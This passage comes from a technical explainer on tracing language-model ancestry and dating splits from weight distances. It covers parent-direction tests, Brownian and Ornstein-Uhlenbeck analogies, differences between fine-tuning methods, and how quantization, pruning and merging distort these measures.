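If the changes are equal in size and $\rho$ is 0.05, the parent scores 0.05 and the child scores $0.95/\sqrt{1.9} \approx 0.69$, so the test is right by a wide margin. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and the child has changed only a tenth as much as its sibling, the parent scores 0.1 but the child scores 0, because $\lambda - \rho = 0$, and the test gets the direction backwards.

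Li and colleagues tried the test on 176 language models from 16 families, each with one base model. They also ran simple versions of the two earlier methods on the same models.

| Method | Correct direction | Base models found (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, all changes | 95.3% | 15 |
| Witness Overlap, main directions of change only | 93.5% | 16 |
| Size of the weights (Neural Phylogeny) | 76.9% | 3 |
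| Outliers (MoTHer) | 74.4% | 3 |

The 95.3% is for a single witness, and averaging over all the available witnesses raised it to 99.4%. The weight-size rule does so badly at finding base models because it works only if the base has smaller weights than all of its descendants.

The 95.3% measures agreement with the ancestry that uploaders declared on Hugging Face model cards, and some of those declarations may be wrong. Most of the descendants were listed as direct children of the base model, which makes the task easier than reconstructing several generations.

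All 73 errors were in cases where $\rho$ was more than half of $\lambda$, which fits the theory. Some involved a fine-tune that had barely changed, including one whose change was over 100,000 times smaller than the witness's. Others involved near-identical siblings, such as three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had changed in almost exactly the same direction ($\rho$ of at least 0.9999), perhaps because their makers had followed the same tutorial. Pruning can also cause errors. When Li and colleagues set the smallest 30% of weights to zero in every descendant of GPT-2, the version that uses all changes was right only about 18% of the time with one witness, probably because pruning gave all the descendants a large change in common.

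A more basic problem appears when the witness descends from the child. Suppose a base model leads to model 1, which leads to model 2, through two perpendicular changes of equal size. If model 2 is the witness, the base scores 0.71 and model 1 scores 0, so the test wrongly identifies model 1 as the parent of the base. In effect, the test picks whichever of the two models is closer to the point where all three lineages meet. It is therefore a form of outgroup rooting, and the investigator has to know that the witness doesn't descend from the child.

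This matters in a dispute where Company A claims that Company B's model came from its own, B claims the reverse, and A offers a public fine-tune of its model as the third model in the test. The three lineages meet at A's model if A is telling the truth, but they also meet there if A copied B's model and somebody then fine-tuned the copy. The test would identify A's model as the parent in both cases.

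### When the true parent is missing

Neighbor joining can add branching points for unobserved ancestors, while MoTHer can only choose parents from the models in its dataset. Given the distances between A, B, C and D, the shortest set of links that connects them all joins B to A, A to C, and C to D. None of the four models descends from another, so every link would be false whichever direction MoTHer gave it.

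Witness Overlap identifies one model as the parent even when the two are siblings. Siblings should both have high scores, whereas a parent should have a low one, so a threshold can help distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues chose the threshold on some families and tested it on others. It was right 82.4% of the time, averaged over parent-child and sibling pairs.

A search can find a real relative of a model and still miss its parent. Ritch examined eight models on Hugging Face that listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent. Their distance from it was 0.287, which is unremarkable for a fine-tune, so an investigator who compared them only with the listed parent would have had no reason to suspect a closer match. But they were only 0.003 to 0.004 from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model from which Alibaba made Qwen3-1.7B.

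Heavy pruning can hide the difference between two candidate parents. One pruned model's listed parent was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the model was about as far from it (a distance of 1.056) as from Qwen3-1.7B (1.034). Ritch then compared the remaining weights directly and found that they differed from the listed parent's by 9.7%, but from Qwen3-1.7B's by only 0.1%.

An investigator can therefore identify the closest of the models they checked, but can't conclude that it is the parent. A very small distance does limit what could be missing. If squared distances add up along the path between two models that are 0.003 apart, any unseen model on that path must be within 0.003 of both. At a distance of 0.287, several generations of unseen fine-tunes could lie between the two models.

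## Does the distance between weights measure the time since a split?

If training moved weights apart at a steady rate, an investigator could date the split between two models by dividing the distance between their weights by that rate. Training follows regular patterns over some stretches, but the rate depends on how the developer trained the model and how far training had already gone.

### Weights change like body sizes

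A site in a DNA sequence has four possible states and may keep the same one for millions of years. A weight can have a huge number of values, and almost every weight shifts slightly at each training step. A weight therefore behaves more like a continuous trait, such as body length, than like a DNA letter.

For continuous traits, biologists often use a model that Joseph Felsenstein developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It assumes that a trait follows Brownian motion, the jittery path of a particle that other particles keep knocking about. In each short period, the trait rises or falls by a small random amount that doesn't depend on earlier changes. The ups and downs average out to zero, but the spread of possible values keeps widening. If the variance grows by $\sigma^2$ per year, then two species that split $T$ years ago have an expected squared difference of

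$$E\big[(x_A - x_B)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2 T$$

This is the DNA clock, $d = 2\mu T$, with a squared difference in place of the number of substitutions. Unlike the proportion of differing DNA sites, which levels off at 0.75, the squared difference can grow without limit.

A single trait makes a poor clock, because the squared difference typically misses its expected value by more than 100%. An investigator can reduce this error by adding up the squared differences over all of a model's weights. With $n$ independent weights, the typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, or less than 0.01% for a billion weights. Real weights aren't independent, so the error is larger, but chance is unlikely to be the main obstacle to dating a model. The harder problem is that nobody outside the developer knows $\sigma^2$.

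### From training steps to distance

Suppose someone copies a checkpoint and trains the copy. Each step subtracts $\eta_t g_t$ from the weights, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient, so the squared distance from the original is

$$\Big\|\sum_t \eta_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \eta_t^2\,\|g_t\|^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{s<t} \eta_s\eta_t\, (g_s \cdot g_t)$$

The first sum adds up the squared lengths of the steps. The second compares every pair of steps and is positive if they mostly point the same way and negative if later steps tend to undo earlier ones.

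If the steps are independent and average out to zero, the second sum should be about zero. Writing $G^2$ for the average squared size of a gradient, the expected squared distance from the original is $G^2 \sum \eta_t^2$. If someone trains two copies, A and B, separately, their contributions add:

$$E\,\|w_A - w_B\|^2 = G^2\Big(\sum_A \eta_t^2 + \sum_B \eta_t^2\Big)$$

This is Brownian motion, with the sum of the squared learning rates taking the place of time.

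At the other extreme, every step points in the same direction. The weights then move in a straight line, and their distance from the original is $G \sum \eta_t$, where $\sum \eta_t$ is the cumulative learning rate.

After 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and gradients of length 1, a random walk ends about 0.1 from its starting point, while a straight path ends 10 away. Doubling the distance from the start takes four times as many steps on a random walk but twice as many on a straight path.

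Individual training steps look mostly random because each uses a small random batch of the training data. In experiments with image-recognition networks, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that the average step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random variation around it. But a small consistent push adds up faster than noise. If the push is 1% of the size of the noise, the two contribute equally to the distance after 10,000 steps, and the push contributes ten times as much after a million. A training run could therefore resemble a random walk at first and later move more like a straight line.

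The noise also depends on the batch size. Hoffer and colleagues show that its variance is proportional to $\eta^2/M$ for a batch of $M$ examples, so an investigator who knew the learning rates but not the batch size couldn't predict the distance.

### The Pythia clock

The best evidence for a clock in language models comes from Pythia, a family of models for which the research group EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training. Ritch measured the Spanner distance, $D$, from each checkpoint of Pythia-410M to the final one. $D^2$ was nearly proportional to the cumulative learning rate remaining after each checkpoint, and a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in $D^2$ ($R^2 = 0.98$).

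This shows that a model's weights can drift in an orderly way over a whole training run. But Ritch knew the learning rate at every step and had the final checkpoint of the same run. An investigator with a suspected copy would have to take the rate of drift from some other training run, and would usually have to guess the copier's learning rates.

It is also unclear what this clock measures. If training steps are independent, the squared distance should follow the sum of the *squared* learning rates. If they all point in one direction, the distance itself should follow the cumulative learning rate. Ritch found that the squared distance follows the cumulative learning rate, which fits neither case exactly. This could happen if steps point in similar directions for a while and then change direction, with each such stretch covering about the same amount of cumulative learning rate.

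However, an $R^2$ of 0.98 is weaker evidence for this particular rule than it seems. Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. On such a schedule, a straight-line fit between the remaining sum of squared learning rates and the remaining cumulative learning rate has an $R^2$ of about 0.97. Replacing the cumulative learning rate with the number of remaining steps still gives about 0.92. Runs with differently shaped schedules would distinguish these possible rules much better.

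Ritch also compared two runs of Pythia-410M that started from the same random weights, one trained on the standard data and the other on a version without duplicate documents. The distance $D$ between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end of training (step 143,000). The last 97% of training added less than 0.1. $D$ can't exceed a right angle (1.571 radians), so the clock was close to saturation after 4,000 steps.

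These two runs also show that a rate measured in one situation can be badly wrong in another. Since $D^2$ can't exceed 2.47, a whole run can add at most 2.47. The first 4,000 steps account for at most about 5% of a run's cumulative learning rate, or 10% for the two runs together, so the whole-run rate predicts a $D^2$ of no more than about 0.25, but the measured value was 2.13. An investigator using the whole-run rate would conclude that each model had completed over 40% of its training. Weights probably change direction fastest near the beginning, when they are still almost random, so the distance should saturate more slowly for a copy of a finished model. Dating that copy would still require a rate measured from similar models at a similar stage.

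### Uneven growth

In earlier experiments, Hoffer and colleagues trained image networks at a constant, high learning rate and found that the distance from the starting weights grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. The weights moved as far between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The pattern was similar for every batch size, but the slope differed.

They explain this slowdown by picturing the training error as a landscape of hills and valleys. To go further, the weights have to get past higher hills, and the time needed to pass a hill grows exponentially with its height. If the height grows in proportion to the distance $d$, reaching that distance takes about $e^d$ steps, so $d$ grows like $\log t$. The measured distances fit this picture, although other mechanisms might produce the same curve.

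Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, studied networks that had already finished training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They resumed training for ten more passes through the data. The networks' performance had stopped improving, but their weights kept moving, in steps of roughly constant length. The squared distance from the finished weights grew as a power of the number of steps:

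$$\|w_t - w_0\|^2 \propto t^c$$

Here $c = 1$ describes Brownian motion and $c = 2$ describes motion in a straight line. Physicists call the motion anomalous diffusion when $c$ is anything other than 1. When Kunin and colleagues changed the learning rate, batch size or momentum (a setting that carries part of each update into the next), $c$ changed too. A higher learning rate lowered $c$ because larger steps make the weights overshoot and swing back, so more of the movement cancels out.

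The exponent can also change during a single run. Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, followed a 14-layer image network for 24,000 steps. At first, over all but the shortest intervals, the squared distance grew faster than it would in Brownian motion. From about step 21,000 it grew more slowly than in Brownian motion, with an exponent of 0.78. At a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of their usual setting, the early exponent was 2, which means the weights were moving in a straight line.

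Direct comparisons also show that updates aren't independent. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the total weight changes from successive passes through the data. In one ImageNet network, each pass soon began to undo part of the previous pass's changes. After the learning rate dropped, successive changes pointed in similar directions again.

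Singh and colleagues also compared the directions of Pythia's weights at different points in training. The average cosine between checkpoints rose from 0.65 to 0.82 as the models got larger. The larger models' weights therefore changed direction less over the same number of steps, so a clock rate measured on a small model may not apply to a large one.

The evidence from late in language-model training is more encouraging. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured how far the weights of five Pythia models moved between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance grew roughly as training time raised to a power between 0.83 and 1.1, close to the power of 1 expected for Brownian motion. So a clock based on squared distance may work quite well over a short, late stretch of one run.

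The models' outputs were a much worse clock over the same 10,000 steps. Kishino and colleagues compared the probabilities that successive checkpoints gave to a fixed set of texts. The squared distance between these probabilities grew in proportion to training time raised to a power of only 0.15 to 0.33. At 0.15, ten times as much training increases the squared distance by about 40%. One reason may be that many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, so the weights can keep drifting without changing the outputs much.

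### How errors in distance become errors in time

The growth pattern determines how precisely a distance can date a split. Suppose the true answer is 10,000 steps and the measured distance is off by 10%. Even if the investigator knows the right pattern and its rate exactly, the estimates are:

| How the distance grows | Steps if distance is 10% too low | Steps if distance is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
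| In a straight line | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| As Brownian motion | 8,100 | 12,100 |
| With exponent 0.78, as late in Chen and colleagues' run | 7,600 | 12,800 |
| As the logarithm of the steps | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| With exponent 0.15, as for Pythia-410M's outputs | 2,500 | 36,000 |

If distance grows with the logarithm of time, a 10% error in the distance is a 10% error in $\log t$. For a split 10,000 steps ago, the estimate could be as low as $10{,}000^{0.9}$, about 4,000 steps, or as high as $10{,}000^{1.1}$, about 25,000. The relative error grows with time, so at a million steps the same 10% allows anything from about 250,000 to 4 million.

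Choosing the wrong pattern can cause a far larger error. Say a test copy reaches a distance of 1 after 1,000 steps, and the suspect model is at a distance of 3. If the weights move in a straight line, the suspect has trained for 3,000 steps. Brownian motion gives 9,000 steps, and logarithmic growth gives a billion. An investigator could narrow the range by training test copies for longer, but would have to guess which settings were used to train the suspect.

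Published training settings are not enough to work out the missing rate. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, compared the typical size of the weights in several models. OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI, have the same listed peak learning rate and weight decay, but the second model's weights are about five times as large. This difference affects even a measure based on angles, because a step of the same length turns the weight vector through only about a fifth of the angle when the weights are five times as large.

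### Weight decay and forgetting

Besides moving in response to the data, weights usually shrink a little at every step. Developers use this weight decay to keep weights from growing too large. In the common version, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,w_t - \eta_t u_t$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $u_t$ is the rescaled gradient. Each step multiplies what remains of the ancestor's weights by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$. After many steps, the fraction left is approximately

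$$\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

so the ancestor's contribution fades exponentially with the cumulative learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, it falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 33,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps only 5% remains. Ding lists these settings for Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, among others. But 0.0003 is the peak learning rate, so the ancestor's weights fade more slowly once the rate starts to fall.

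Biologists have a similar model for traits that can't drift freely. A bird's beak, for instance, may vary by chance, but selection keeps pulling it back towards the size that works best for the local seeds. In the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a trait makes the random movements of Brownian motion but is also pulled towards a fixed point, more strongly the further away it gets. If the strength of the pull is $\alpha$, two species that split $T$ years ago and have the same optimum have an expected squared difference of

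$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-2\alpha T}\right)$$

For recent splits, this is close to the Brownian value, $2\sigma^2 T$. For old splits, it levels off at $\sigma^2/\alpha$, so the trait no longer contains information about the date.

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero at each step with strength $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the decay coefficient. If the rest of training were pure noise at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, the squared distance between two copies would reach 86% of its maximum after each had trained for 33,000 steps, 98% after 67,000 and 99.8% after 100,000. With a measurement error of 1%, 100,000 steps would then be indistinguishable from a million.

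The training data also pull on the weights. Kunin and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about the noise, training a linear regression model follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process exactly, with a pull towards the best-fitting solution. They need further simplifying assumptions for deep networks. If two developers train copies of a model on different data, the copies may be pulled towards different points, just as two bird species may adapt to different seeds. The distance between them would then level off at a value that depends partly on how different the data are, so a large distance wouldn't necessarily mean an old split.

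Training can make an ancestor hard to detect even when weight decay is weak. Pythia-410M used a weaker decay, $\lambda = 0.01$, which on its own would shrink the starting weights to about 79% of their original size by the end of training. But Ding reports little similarity between the first and last checkpoints in many of the Pythia models' weight matrices. In one type of attention matrix in Pythia-410M, the typical weight grew from 0.0023 to 0.0180, so the change from training was much larger than the starting weights.

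By a rough calculation, if 79% of the starting weights survive and everything training added is perpendicular to them, the cosine between the first and last versions of that matrix is about 0.1. Unrelated versions would typically have a cosine of around 0.001, because each of these matrices has about a million weights. The relation would still be obvious, even though the starting weights make up only about 1% of the final matrix's squared size.

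An investigator may be able to prove that two models are related long after the clock has become useless for dating their split. Detecting a relation only requires a trace of the ancestor that is clearly stronger than chance, while dating the split also requires knowing how quickly that trace faded.

### The clock counts training, not days

Even a perfect clock for weights would measure only the amount of training, and converting that to days requires more information. A cumulative learning rate of 0.3 could come from 1,000 steps at 0.0003 or from 10,000 steps at 0.00003. Those 10,000 steps would take under six hours at two seconds per step, but about a week at one minute per step. Whoever copied the model may also have paused training for months.

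A stored checkpoint doesn't change, just as an influenza virus doesn't mutate in a freezer. So no clock could distinguish a copy stolen in May from one downloaded in July if both then went through the same training.

Some changes also increase the distance between weights without any training. Ritch found that quantizing a model, by storing each weight in only 4 bits, moved it 0.258 from the original, further than the median fine-tune (0.141). An investigator who didn't recognize the quantization could mistake a few minutes of file conversion for a substantial training run.

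A good clock could still set the latest possible date for a copy. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 September, and its distance from the original implies at least 20 days of training on any hardware the company could have had. The company must then have taken the copy by 12 August. If the owner didn't publish the weights until 20 August, that would be strong evidence of a leak or theft. The investigator would have to rule out quantization and unusually high learning rates, which could produce the same distance in less time. The clock couldn't set an earliest date, because the company could have taken the copy long before training and left it on a disk.

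## Why does fine-tuning make the clock run at different rates?

Unlike a species' mutation rate, the speed at which a model's weights change is largely the developer's choice. It depends on several settings, and few developers publish all of them.

### Settings that change the rate

The learning rate has the most obvious effect. Suppose two people fine-tune the same model for 1,000 steps, one at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the other at 0.0001. If the gradients are similar, the second model moves ten times as far, so its squared distance from the original is 100 times as large. An investigator who assumed the lower learning rate for both would overestimate the number of steps in the second run by a factor of 10 if the weights move in a straight line, and by a factor of 100 if they follow a random walk.

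How far a weight moves at a given learning rate depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Under the simplest rule, a weight with a gradient 100 times as large moves 100 times as far. Most developers of language models use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. As Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, a weight under Adam typically moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small.

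Batch size also affects the clock's rate. With four times as many examples in each batch, a developer gets through the same data in a quarter of the steps, so a clock that counts steps and one that counts examples would differ by a factor of four.

With a LoRA adapter, the learning rate applies to the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so it no longer directly determines how far the full matrix, $W + BA$, moves. Weight decay shrinks only $B$ and $A$, not the parent's weights $W$, so it pulls the model back towards its parent.

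If $B$ has $r$ columns, the change $BA$ has rank at most $r$, meaning that at most $r$ independent patterns are needed to build it. Horwitz and colleagues therefore judge how closely two LoRA models are related by the rank of the difference between them, not its size. If two children of one parent have adapters of rank 8 and 16, their weights differ by a matrix of rank at most 24. Rank helps with drawing a tree, but it would make a bad clock, because the developer sets its maximum before training starts and an adapter will usually have the same rank after an hour of training as after a week.

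Within a single run, more training usually means a larger distance. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) measured the change in the weights at five points between steps 10 and 200 in 60 short fine-tuning runs, which covered four models and three kinds of training data. The change grew substantially with all three kinds of data. An investigator with several checkpoints from one run could probably put them in order, even without knowing how much time separated them.

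### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies example answers and trains the model to make them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Many developers use supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning.

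Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared the weights of published models before and after each of these stages. They measured the relative change, the size of the difference divided by the size of the original weights. *PRISM* (2026) did much the same for reinforcement learning and for mid-training, a stage of large-scale training between pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Stage | Relative change | Source |
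|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10 models | 0.006 to 0.290 | Qi and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, 12 models | 0.0003 to 0.007 | Qi and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model, 4 models | 0.001 to 0.005 | Qi and colleagues |
| Mid-training, Granite 3.3 and Nemotron-H | 0.112 to 0.177 | *PRISM* |
| Reinforcement learning after mid-training, same two models | 0.0003 | *PRISM* |

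The table leaves out three of Qi and colleagues' measurements because they may use the wrong parent. Two are for 14B models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. Their relative changes from Qwen3-14B were almost the same (0.084 and 0.0825), which Qi and colleagues take as a sign that data and computing matter more than the choice of method. But *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists both as children of Qwen3-14B-Base and reports that 68.3% of the reinforcement-learning model's weights were still identical to those of Qwen3-14B-Base. If this parentage is right, both measurements mostly reflect the gap between Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-14B. Ritch found a gap of 0.094 between the corresponding 1.7B models.

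The third measurement, 0.081 for an 8B model trained by reinforcement learning, may have a similar explanation. Calibrating a clock with these figures would give far too high a rate for reinforcement learning.

Finished models differ in how long their makers trained them, so the table shows amounts of change, not rates. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, training the same 1.5B model with each method on maths, science, logic and coding, using LoRA throughout. The average size of the change was 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning and about 0.03 for reinforcement learning, about 250 times smaller.

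Part of such a gap can come from the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky say that developers typically use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning because large updates make it unstable, and in their own tests training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, emphasize the data instead, since a model that learns from text close to what it would have written anyway doesn't need to change much. They also found small, scattered changes after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers, so the name of the method doesn't reliably indicate how fast the weights change.

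The rate can also change a lot within one run. In *PRISM*'s 960-step reinforcement learning runs, the weights moved mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the distance levelled off, so a clock would have barely advanced in the second half of training. Supervised fine-tuning can keep moving the weights away for much longer. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found moderate changes in a 4B model after 2 passes through a maths dataset and extremely large ones after 32.

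### Counting the weights that changed

Biologists count the sites where two sequences differ, and an investigator could similarly count the weights that differ between two models. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, but only 6% to 15% did after supervised fine-tuning. In newer models, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that 36% to 92% stayed the same after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. A typical supervised run therefore changes nearly every weight, which leaves the count close to saturation.

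Reinforcement learning leaves more of the weights looking unchanged, but many of them did move. Developers usually release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that rounding hides any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 for the change to show, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. In their experiments, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same.

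During training, developers normally keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, which accumulates the small changes. In one run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), an update changed all but 0.54% of the weights in that copy but left the 16-bit version almost entirely unchanged. An investigator normally gets only the 16-bit version, where rounding hides some of the changes the clock is meant to count.

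The count of unchanged weights also depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5B maths model, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that 53.8% of weights stayed the same, using a rule equivalent to exact equality. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% for the same model because it ignores differences below 0.00001. By that second rule, 60% of weights were unchanged in one model trained by supervised fine-tuning, but only 47% in one trained by reinforcement learning. An investigator who guessed the training method from the count, then chose a clock rate to match, would have been wrong about both of these models.

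### Changes that look like age

Ritch measured the Spanner distance, $D$, after two very short fine-tuning runs. It was 0.0046 after ten steps and 0.0176 after a hundred, so the squared distance rose about 15-fold for ten times as many steps. A random walk would give a 10-fold rise, and movement in a straight line would give a 100-fold rise. Two measurements can't establish a growth law, and a learning rate that rose during the first few steps could also explain why the increase exceeded 10-fold.

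Extrapolating from these two runs still gives a useful sense of scale for quantization. The squared distance for 4-bit quantization is about 215 times that of the 100-step run. If the 15-fold growth continued, the quantized models would look as if somebody had fine-tuned them for this long:

| Edit | $D$ from the original | Apparent fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.020 | about 125 steps |
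| 4-bit quantization | 0.258 | about 10,000 steps |
| 3-bit quantization | 0.528 | about 34,000 steps |

Quantization can also hide real training. If the squared distances add, 100 steps of fine-tuning would raise the distance of a 4-bit model only from 0.2580 to 0.2586. Quantization is usually easy to recognize because the weights have so few distinct values, and an investigator who recognized it could quantize the original in the same way and measure the distance from that quantized copy. This would work only if they could reproduce the method closely, since different ways of rounding to 4 bits give different weights.

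Pruning makes a model look even older than it is. The three models with neurons and internal coordinates removed had a median distance of 1.056, far more than an ordinary fine-tune. Comparing only the surviving weights can reveal the error, as it did for the pruned Qwen model whose listed parent was doubtful.

Continued pretraining, meaning long further training on new data, brings the distance between a model and its ancestor close to the maximum. The median distance for nine such pairs was 1.441. Its square is 84% of the highest possible squared distance, so further training can't add much. After pruning followed by distillation, the median was 1.565, so close to the value for unrelated models that the distance can't distinguish a long history from no shared history.

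### Could a relaxed clock rescue the dates?

A relaxed clock allows for uneven rates, but when biologists used one to date marsupials and other mammals, the fastest branch had changed only 2.7 times as fast as the slowest. The spread for models can be much larger. In Zhu, Jin and colleagues' experiment, the squared distances for the two methods differed by a factor of about 60,000. If the runs were about equally long, then under a random-walk clock one method would take more than 160 years to cover a distance that the other covers in a day. A relaxed clock with a prior wide enough to cover both rates would give a range of dates that reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to be useful.

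A separate prior for each training method would be better. The investigator could first look for signs of the method. A low-rank difference suggests an adapter, while Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes from full reinforcement learning have nearly the maximum rank. But supervised fine-tuning alone produced relative changes from 0.006 to 0.290, and the squares of those values differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Some of that range must come from longer training rather than faster change. To separate the two, someone would have to collect the learning rates, batch sizes and step counts of many published models.

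Some relaxed clocks also assume that a branch's rate resembles its parent's. That might hold for successive versions from one lab, but not when another company copies a model and trains it differently. A company could also choose an unusual learning rate to hide the date, a problem that doesn't arise when dating mammals.

The clock would also need calibrations from the suspect's own branch, or from models trained in the same way. Dated releases might provide them. Suppose a company releases versions on 1 June, 1 July and 1 August, and their squared distances from the original model are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. A root-to-tip regression would put the start of training at about 1 April. This assumes that the company trained each version from the previous one and that the squared distance grew at a steady rate. If the company trained every version separately from the same copy, the differences between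 them would not show when it took the copy.

The most favourable case for a clock is a pair of siblings trained under one known recipe. *PRISM* tests this with two copies of Granite 3.3 that went through mid-training with different data mixtures but matched training intensity. The mixtures greatly affected what the models learned: after reinforcement learning, one scored 35.5% on a set of difficult science questions and the other 52.9%. But mid-training had moved the two copies almost exactly the same distance from the base model, 0.177 and 0.175. The same experiment with Nemotron-H gave distances of 0.113 and 0.112.

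If the recipe is fixed, the clock can still work when the data changes. An investigator could train a test copy under that recipe, record how the distance grows, and use that record to estimate how long the suspect model had trained. The two Granite runs showed only that equal amounts of training gave equal distances, so they didn't test whether this estimate would be accurate.

The investigator would also need the parent's weights. The two Granite siblings had moved in partly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.52 between their changes. By a rough calculation, the squared distance between them was only about 48% of the sum of their squared distances from the parent. Someone who had only the two siblings and assumed they had changed independently would estimate about half the true amount of training.

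In a dispute, usually only the suspect knows the training recipe, so a more realistic use of the clock is to check the suspect's account. If a company says it trained a model for 500 steps with particular settings, an investigator can repeat the run and see whether it produces about the same distance.

### Losing the date before losing the ancestor

A model's ancestor can be obvious even when its weights can't show how long ago the two diverged. After reinforcement learning, a third or more of a copy's weights are often identical to the original's. Two unrelated models stored in bfloat16 would match at only about one position in a thousand, assuming their weights follow similar bell curves. The overlap therefore establishes ancestry beyond reasonable doubt, but the weights have changed little, and rounding has hidden some of the change. A 4-bit copy is also unmistakably related to the original,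 whether its owner trained it for a month or not at all.

Detection can also fail, but a more sensitive test may still find the ancestor, as neuron matching did for Llama 3.2-1B after Spanner missed it. A more sensitive test can't give a date unless the investigator also learns how fast the weights were changing.

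## What does merging models do to the tree and to the dates?

A developer can merge two models in minutes, without any training. The merged model has two parents, so it has no correct place in a tree that allows each model only one parent. Merging also changes the weights by amounts unrelated to elapsed time, so a merged model can look much younger or older than it is.

### How merging changes distances

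Developers mostly merge models that share an ancestor. Call the ancestor's weights $p$, and suppose that two developers fine-tune it into $a = p + u$ and $b = p + v$. The simplest merge is the average:

$$m = \frac{a+b}{2} = p + \frac{u+v}{2}$$

Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and each have squared length $s$. Most siblings are close to perpendicular. Li and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.0006 between the changes in two fine-tunes of the same model. The squared distance from the ancestor to the merge is then $(s+s)/4 = s/2$. If squared distance grows in proportion to training time, the merge looks half as old as either parent. If the changes partly overlap, with cosine $\rho$, the squared distance is $s(1+\rho)/2$ and the error is smaller.

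Something similar happens when two populations interbreed, which biologists call admixture. *The genomic footprints of migration* (Williams and Huber, 2025) explains that the mixed population is genetically closer to an outgroup than either of its sources is, and that the effect is largest when the sources contribute equally.

Other merging methods work on the changes $u$ and $v$, known as task vectors. In task arithmetic, the developer adds task vectors to the ancestor, often after scaling them. TIES first discards the smallest changes. Where the remaining changes disagree about whether a weight should rise or fall, it picks one direction and averages only the changes that agree with it. TIES can shorten or lengthen the distance, because discarding the smallest changes shortens it and leaving out the conflicting ones lengthens it.

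DARE drops most of the changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by 10. Each surviving change then contributes 100 times as much to the squared distance, but because only a tenth of them survive, the total is about 10 times as large.

The table shows how old each merge would look if every fine-tune had trained for 20 days.

| Merge | Squared distance from the ancestor | Apparent training |
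|---|---|---|
| Average of two siblings | $s/2$ | 10 days |
| Average of four siblings | $s/4$ | 5 days |
| Average of the ancestor and one child | $s/4$ | 5 days |
| Both siblings' changes added to the ancestor | $2s$ | 40 days |
| One child's change multiplied by 1.5 | $2.25s$ | 45 days |
| One child after DARE drops 90% of its changes | $10s$ | 200 days |

Ritch's measurements agree with two of these rows. Qwen3-1.7B and its base model are 0.287 apart, so their average should be 0.1435 from each. The measured distances were 0.143 to 0.146, which when squared are about a quarter of the squared distance between the two models. When Ritch multiplied the change from base to Qwen3-1.7B by 1.5, the resulting model was 0.430 from the base, almost exactly 1.5 times 0.287. These results weren't guaranteed, because the Spanner distance compares products of weights and not the weights themselves.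 They don't directly test the row for two siblings, because Qwen3-1.7B descends from the model it was averaged with.

Ritch found a median distance of 0.146 across 32 pairs of a merged model and one of its parents, close to the 0.141 for ordinary fine-tunes. An investigator who compared a merge with only one parent would probably take it for a fine-tune. A DARE merge is easier to notice, since Ritch's was 0.77 to 0.81 from each parent.

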